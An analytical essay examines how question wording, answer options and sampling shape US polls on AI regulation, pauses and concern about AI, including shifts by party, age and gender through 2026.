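- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it.

Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. The second statement also contains two claims, so anyone who accepted only one had no accurate answer.

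Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured the problem by reversing statements. They randomly showed people either a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, or its opposite. Without any bias, as many people would accept the first version as reject the second. On most of their 53 questions, the two shares differed, and the bias sometimes inflated a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, averaging the two versions removes it:

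real support = ½ × (share who agree with the statement + share who disagree with its opposite)

The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire has no reversed versions of its statements. If it had included one, and 62% of respondents had disagreed that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, the best estimate of support for the third statement would be 72%, not 82%.

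The choice of verb can matter as much. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "allow" them. *Forbid Or Allow?* (Frankovic) reports that 54% would forbid the speeches but 75% would not allow them, though both answers amount to the same policy. "Forbid" sounds harsh, "allow" can sound like approval, and people without strong views may avoid endorsing either. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the two verbs again in the 1970s, and *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) cites 36 more recent replications in ten countries. But the gap doesn't always appear. In a 1989 American experiment about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it.

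A question about making advanced AI illegal may therefore get less support than one about not building it yet. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies "should not build" smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, but only 63% would make more powerful systems illegal until research had proved them safe, even when the alternative was no regulation. The questions also differed in format and in the AI they described, so the choice between "should not build" and "make illegal" may explain only a small part of that gap.

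Loaded words and endorsements seem to have smaller effects. In 1974 Schuman and Presser found that 65.8% of Americans would let someone make a speech against religion, and 71.7% would if the question mentioned "the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues found the same effect in new American samples but not in British ones, so identical wording can affect the two countries differently. For AI, the best test of naming experts on only one side is YouGov's April 2023 experiment, which compared three wordings. Naming them raised support for a pause slightly, but the increase could have been chance. Extra detail can also change the share on one side of a question but not the other. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72% favored slowing AI down in both the short and longer versions of a 2023 AI Policy Institute question. The share who wanted to speed up was 8% in the short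 version and 15% in the longer one.

Adding a condition can make a proposal hard to oppose. In December 2023, the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reported that 64% supported giving the government the capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research "if it is deemed necessary", and 16% opposed it. Five months earlier, 49% of voters polled by the institute had supported a legally enforced pause. Someone who thinks a shutdown will never be necessary can still support the power to order one. "Until proven safe" similarly appeals both to people who expect proof within a year and to people who expect it never to come. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% opposed superhuman AI, and more than half of those opponents chose a condition of this kind.

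Leaving out a "not sure" option can turn a near tie into a majority. The Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, asked people to choose between banning research to improve AI and leaving AI unregulated. It found 30% for the ban, 34% for unregulated AI and 36% unsure. Without the "not sure" option, the ban would have won by 52% to 48% if six in ten of the unsure had picked it, and lost by 56% to 44% if four in ten had.

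### What voters prefer to a ban

In the AI Policy Institute's third pairing, voters preferred required standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They therefore ranked the three policies consistently, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

If everyone answered all three questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. This fits the AI Policy Institute's reading of the result as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition. The policy would allow more powerful systems once research had shown them to be safe, so the institute's term "outright ban" is too strong. A permanent ban would presumably have won less than 21%.

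The institute says most of its policy questions pair each option with its strongest objection. Some do, but these three don't. The no-regulation option leaves out the usual arguments for it, such as faster medical research or staying ahead of China, and makes users solely responsible for illegal activity. The standards option mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but no drawbacks. The 78% therefore comes from a question that gave respondents a fairly easy choice.

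The order of the options probably didn't help the winning ones. People filling in a survey themselves tend to pick answers near the top of a list, but the winning option comes second in all three pairings in the published questionnaire.

Searchlight's question resembles the institute's pairing of a ban with no regulation, yet the institute's ban won by 46 points and Searchlight's lost by 4, probably because the two bans cover different things. Searchlight's ban on research to improve AI could include work on making a chatbot more accurate or helping a doctor read a scan. The institute's ban would affect only systems more powerful than today's, and only until research had proved them safe.

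A forced-choice question from 2024 is harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports a June poll of 1,481 voters on four approaches, ranging from pausing AI to letting companies develop it freely. It reports 80% support for mandatory safety measures and 24% for self-regulation. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't come from a single choice among the four. The press release doesn't give the share who wanted a pause.

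In the June 2026 survey, the institute also tested support for federal oversight in eight ways:

| Question | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Required standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
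| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% |

The highest and lowest figures are 19 points apart, far more than chance would produce. But the questions describe different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap. The closest thing to a repeated question is the one on formal review, which had 65% support as a single proposal with arguments on both sides and 68% when set against light-touch oversight. That difference could easily be chance. The institute says it used split samples for some topics, showing different versions to random groups, but its published results don't show which questions were split.

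A parallel set of questions covered data centres in the respondent's community. Voters preferred a ban on new ones to data centres without AI rules by 57% to 21%, but preferred data centres whose AI systems had guardrails to a ban by 47% to 38%. Support for the local ban fell 19 points when voters could choose rules instead, less than half the 42-point fall for the ban on more powerful AI. Guardrails on AI systems do little about noise, water or electricity bills, which may be why support for the local ban fell less.

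### When caution has a price

Mentioning a policy's downside can reduce support for it if respondents care about that downside. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When Pew added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%.

The downside given in most AI polls, slower development, is much milder. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. But about two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so for many of them slower development is a benefit. A closer equivalent of the Iraq question would mention a delayed medicine or a lost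 pay rise.

Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, but 8 in 10 voters in the Fox News poll of December 2025 still chose careful development over racing China. Balara reports that Fox News drew its sample of 1,001 people at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them by phone, which makes the result more credible.

The AI Policy Institute had found something similar in late June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, the careful option involved keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters may have chosen it for national security reasons. In the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted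 it to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, concluded that voters did not see stopping AI development "as an option".

America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling effort, tested whether views on AI change when respondents spend longer thinking about China. In May 2024 its pollster asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. The pollster then raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI and repeated the question. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for speed rose from 19% to 33%.

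The same people answered both times, so differences between samples can't explain the shift. But the questions in between focused on the danger from China, and some respondents may have guessed why they were seeing the first question again. The 16-point drop shows how far a one-sided campaign might move opinion, at least for a few minutes. In Britain, Public First included the possibility of a Chinese lead in the choice it offered, and opinion split almost evenly.

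Many Americans seem to want both US leadership in AI and safety rules that might slow it down. In the Gallup poll, 79% called it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also found strong support for keeping an edge over China. Polls can therefore make the public look keen to race if they ask only about leadership, or keen to slow down if they ask only about safety.

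The next table starts with a proposal that has no stated drawback and moves to harder choices. The first row comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

| Choice | Source | Stop | Rules or care | Speed, no rules or opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful systems | Verasight, 2026 | – | 89% | Not given | Not given |
| Safety tests, with objections about slower innovation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | – | 71% | 13% | 16% |
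| Safety rules even if slower, or speed | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | – | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Careful development or staying ahead of China | Balara, 2025 | – | About 80% | About 20% | None |
| Limits or speed, after questions on China | America's New Majority Project, 2024 | – | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 63% | – | 17% | 19% |
| Ban on research to improve AI or unregulated AI | Searchlight Institute | 30% | – | 34% | 36% |
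| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or required standards | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 21% | 66% | – | 13% |

Support for rules or caution stays above 65% in every row where it was an option, except after the questions on China, where it still leads by 17 points. Support for stopping falls from 63% to 21%. This fits CBS News' finding that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped.

### Wording gaps are larger than most changes over time

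The AI Policy Institute had asked about the same three pairings in January 2025, in similar words. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) makes a rare comparison possible:

| Pairing | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% unsure | 63% to 17%, 19% unsure |
| Standards or ban | 58% to 20%, 22% unsure | 66% to 21%, 13% unsure |
| Standards or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% unsure | 78% to 8%, 14% unsure |

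Given the two margins of error, a change of about 5.5 points is enough to be statistically significant. Support for a ban over no regulation rose by 15 points, and the share of people who were unsure fell by almost the same amount. Among people who took a side, support for the ban rose from 73% to 79%, which is just enough to be significant. When the alternative was required standards, support for a ban barely changed.

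The surveys differed in other ways too. The second covered only likely voters and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Both changes could have reduced the share of people who were unsure. The first survey described a ban on "larger" systems and the second a ban on "more powerful" ones. The earlier version of the standards required a government board to approve each model before release, and dropping that requirement may have made the standards more popular.

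Even if the 15-point rise is real, it is much smaller than the 42-point difference between two questions in the June 2026 survey. Most changes in other polls are smaller still. Concern rose 14 points in Pew's polling in 2023, and "more harm" answers rose 11 points in Quinnipiac's.

Another pair of questions from the institute shows how a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in opinion. In January 2025, 52% prioritized keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies over giving developers freedom to innovate. In June 2026, 71% did, but the first option then also included maintaining "America's strategic advantage". There is no way to tell how much of the 19-point rise came from the added words.

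General feelings about AI vary just as much between pollsters. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports on a March survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, in which 40% were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% were both. Three months later, 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited, and 37% felt both equally. Concern was 29 points higher in the Pew poll, a gap almost twice as large as the entire rise in concern in Pew's series since 2021. Similar shares gave the middle answer in both polls, so the gap doesn't come from one poll leaving it out.

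### How firm are the answers?

The "pseudo-opinions" that Rethink Priorities warns about are a more serious problem than any single choice of words. If people make up an answer on the spot, they have no existing opinion for better wording to uncover.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, yet 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Someone who truly expected a one-in-seven chance of extinction would probably worry more. The same survey also tested two ways of asking about a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The wording made little difference, with 59% saying they agreed with the statement and 58% saying they supported it, but the researchers cautioned that agreement might not carry over to specific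 policies.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that people have no opinion. Immigration has divided American politics for decades, and answers about it still depend on the question. In a March 2026 test by Strength In Numbers, describing a policy as a "path to citizenship" instead of "amnesty" moved net support by 60 points. People can sincerely hold values that conflict, such as fairness and compassion, and the wording brings one or the other to mind.

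Polls that ask about AI on its own can overstate how much it matters to voters. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In June, 74% of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute expected AI to become a more important political issue. Neither question required people to weigh AI against prices, health care or crime, and mentioning a subject makes it seem more important. After the 2008 election, Pew found that 58% of voters picked the economy as their top issue from a list, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words.

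AI has ranked low when respondents have had to compare it with other dangers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI while 42% chose nuclear war. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in its 2024 press release that AI was less salient than other political topics. It wants politicians to act on AI, so it had no reason to play down voters' interest. This evidence is old for such a fast-moving subject, and AI may well rank higher now.

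How high a priority voters give an issue affects how long their opinions on it are likely to last. A voter who supports a ban but rarely thinks about it might change their mind after seeing a few advertisements about China, or after a favourite politician opposes the ban.

### Does agreement across many wordings settle the matter?

Defenders of these polls can reply that if a majority wants rules whether the pollster calls them standards, reviews, limits or guardrails, the wording can't explain the whole result. The AI Policy Institute makes this argument about its eight questions, on all of which respondents favored oversight by at least 5 to 2.

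Evidence of public support for caution is stronger when polls with different sponsors and methods agree. Gallup, Fox News and a conservative group all found more support for caution than for speed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which doesn't campaign on AI, found that 65% of adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate it. In a University of Maryland survey, respondents considered the argument that regulation would harm innovation and were receptive to it, but majorities of both parties still supported all five domestic regulations tested (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

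Polls add less evidence of support when their questions lean the same way. Fox News offered voters a "careful" approach and Gallup offered the option to "maintain" safety rules, but few people oppose care or want to abolish safety rules. The 50% to 33% lead for limits after the questions on China is more persuasive, because the survey had just given respondents reasons to choose speed.

Support for a ban on AI development also depends on the question. A ban wins, roughly ties or loses heavily depending on how far it goes and what the alternative is. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every pause poll from 2023 and 2025, but those polls were an easier test because they asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, and none offered required safety standards as the alternative.

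## Which groups have changed their minds?

In Pew's surveys, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. But Democrats grew more concerned after 2023 while Republicans grew less concerned, and the views of adults under 30 moved in the opposite direction from those of people aged 50 to 64.

These shifts are in unease about AI. The evidence on support for pausing or slowing AI is all from the US, and it is thinner because it consists mostly of one-off polls by different pollsters.

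### Democrats caught up with Republicans

Among Democrats and independents who lean towards the party, the share more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Republicans started out more worried, but the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, which implies that roughly 46% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2021. Concern therefore jumped by a similar amount in both parties between 2021 and 2023, and the parties diverged only afterwards. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question was worded slightly differently,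 asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they do. The wording probably mattered little, since the national figure hardly changed when Pew dropped the explanation in 2022.

The party shifts after 2023 nearly cancel out in the national total. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report on a February survey for Pew in which Democrats and those leaning Democratic made up 49% of adults, and the Republican equivalent 45%. Applying those shares to both years gives:

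- Democrats: 0.49 × 5 = +2.5 points
- Republicans: 0.45 × −9 = −4.1 points
- Total: −1.6 points

The national figure fell from 52% to 50%. Rounding and the few people who lean toward neither party can explain the rest.

Both shifts are too large to be chance. The February survey had a margin of error of 2.2 points for Democrats and 2.3 for Republicans. If the 2023 and 2025 surveys were about as precise, a change of a little over 3 points in either party would be statistically significant.

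Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two polls, which may explain part of the change. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose 20 points to 74%. The national figure rose only 5 points. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and some may also worry less about what it oversees. But Trump's return can't be the main reason for Democrats' growing concern, because 15 points of the 20-point rise in concern came before 2024.

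### Young adults are no longer the least worried

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
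| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Pew emphasises the 13-point rise among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026. The figure for people aged 50 to 64 fell 12 points, reversing two-thirds of their earlier increase. Under-30s are about a fifth of American adults and people aged 50 to 64 about a quarter, so the rise added 2.6 points to the national figure and the fall subtracted about 3.

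Many young adults must have changed their minds to produce the 13-point rise in concern among under-30s. About a quarter of the under-30s of 2023 had turned 30 by 2026 and been replaced by younger people. If nobody had changed their mind, those newcomers would have to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced to account for the rise. By the same arithmetic, party switching is unlikely to have caused most of the fall among Republicans.

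Gallup found the same pattern with a different question. The share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. If under-30s are a fifth of the population, the share among everyone older must have fallen from about 42% to 37%.

Gallup highlights the latest one-year rise among young adults, 11 points, as the largest in any age group. But the national figure rose 8 points that year, which means the figure for people over 30 rose by about 7. Young adults stand out much more over three years than over the last one.

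Jobs are one likely reason. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over two years in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% over one year in Gallup's.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to think AI might cause human extinction. Yet the oldest adults were the most supportive of a pause in Rethink Priorities' polling, and younger adults were the least concerned about AI in daily life in Pew's survey that summer.

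Their everyday concern has since caught up, but it is unclear whether their support for slowing AI has too. Recent polls on its pace disagree about age:

- In February 2026, Pew found almost no difference, with 61% to 65% of every age group saying AI was advancing too quickly.
- In late May, YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.
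- In September, AP-NORC found that under-30s were more worried about the pace than people aged 60 or over, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report.

### How far does a small group have to move?

A national poll of 1,000 to 1,500 people often includes only 200 to 300 young adults. If support among them is near 50%, it has to change by 10.3 points between two separate polls to rule out chance when each poll includes 300 young adults, by 11.3 points with 250 and by 12.7 points with 200. These figures use the Annenberg Public Policy Center's design effect of 1.67, which is fairly typical. The changes are about twice as large as a full sample of 1,000 would need.

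Gallup's article doesn't give the number of young adults surveyed. If there were about 250 in each survey, the 11-point rise since 2025 would be right at the threshold for statistical significance. The 17-point rise since 2023 would pass it even with 200 in each. Showing that one group moved more than another is harder, because both groups' changes are subject to sampling error. The 4-point difference between the changes among young adults and everyone else over the last year is far too small to show this.

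The next table applies this test to shifts in several groups. The Pew thresholds assume that its 2023 and 2025 surveys were as precise as its February 2026 survey, and the Gallup thresholds assume 200 to 300 people in each group.

| Group | Question | Period | Change | Change needed | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Pew: more concerned than excited | 2023 to 2025 | +5 | About 3 | Yes |
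| Republicans | Pew: more concerned than excited | 2023 to 2025 | −9 | About 3 | Yes |
| Under 30 | Pew: more concerned than excited | 2023 to 2026 | +13 | About 7 | Yes |
| Aged 50–64 | Pew: more concerned than excited | 2023 to 2026 | −12 | About 5 | Yes |
| Under 30 | Gallup: more harm than good | 2023 to 2026 | +17 | 10 to 13 | Yes |
| Under 30 | Gallup: more harm than good | 2025 to 2026 | +11 | 10 to 13 | Unclear |
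| Under 30 | Annenberg: negative impact on the US | Spring to summer 2026 | −6 | 12 | No |
| People who don't use AI | Annenberg: negative impact on the US | Spring to summer 2026 | +8 | 12 | No |
| Republicans | Annenberg: too little regulation | Spring to summer 2026 | +5 | 8 | No |

Annenberg divides its respondents into ten overlapping groups by party, age and use of AI. Across the two questions about AI's impact and regulation, none of the 20 shifts between the two waves passes the test for statistical significance. The test is too strict here, because most of the respondents were the same people both times. If it allowed for that, one or two of the 7-point shifts might pass, but about one of the 20 would pass by chance alone.

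By contrast, the national rise in opposition to new local data centres came from both parties. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, and both changes are clearly larger than chance would explain.

Results for small groups can be misleading for reasons other than sampling error. In late May, YouGov found that 32% of under-30s supported data centres in their community and 50% opposed them. A few weeks later, Annenberg found 8% support and 70% opposition. Annenberg also let people answer "neither", but even among those who took a side, support was 39% in YouGov's poll and 10% in Annenberg's. Among people over 30, the two polls were only about 5 points apart. Insincere opt-in respondents posing as young adults could explain why the polls disagree so much about this group. Pew's randomly recruited panel is a safer guide to young adults' views.

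### Women, men and people who use AI

Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Since 25% of all adults opposed it, that implies roughly 30% of men and 20% of women did. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar divide in February 2026, when 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. That 10-point gap is larger than the roughly 3 points needed to be statistically significant.

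The two questions are too different to show whether the gap has grown. Unequal access to chatbots can't fully explain the gap, because by 2026 half of men and 47% of women used them, though men were more likely to use them daily. Expecting AI to become extremely powerful doesn't seem to be why women favour a pause either, since in 2023 they were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

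People who use AI a lot are much more hopeful about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The two groups differed far less on policy. 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that gap could be due to chance.

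Trends in these groups' views are risky to interpret because people move between the groups. The share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between Annenberg's two waves. If some of the new non-users had stopped because they disliked AI, non-users would look more negative even if nobody had changed their mind. The pattern also doesn't hold across age groups, since under-30s are both the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

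### Is slowing AI becoming a partisan issue?

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference by political identity in support for a pause, though Democrats were more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI. In 2025, Public First found that Trump voters were more likely than Democrats to support slowing AI research. Balara reports that majorities in every group favored careful development in the Fox News poll of December 2025.

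Polls from 2026 on the pace of AI suggest that the parties may since have moved apart, with Democrats now more cautious than Republicans. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, Labow reports.

Even if each poll had only 500 people from each party, a difference of about 11 points between the two gaps would rule out chance. Any house effect that moved both parties equally would cancel out. But AP-NORC's mention of the U.S. could have made Republicans in particular think of China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll published that month, Trump's voters were especially likely to value staying ahead of other countries. Americans as a whole were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind.

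Between the two polls, Trump said he opposed a slowdown. That could also have made Republicans more comfortable with the pace of AI development, since voters often take their cue from party leaders on subjects they haven't thought about much. This explanation is plausible but not established, because only one poll was taken after he spoke, and a different pollster ran the earlier one.

Neither party has yet gained a clear advantage with voters on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

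Republicans were more uneasy about AI than Democrats in 2023, but this is almost certainly no longer true. The evidence for this change is strong because Pew asked the same question each time. Democrats may now be slightly more uneasy. In February 2026, 43% of them and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society. It is much less certain that the parties differ on slowing AI, and there is even less evidence that they differ on a pause. After Trump had argued against a slowdown, 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly.
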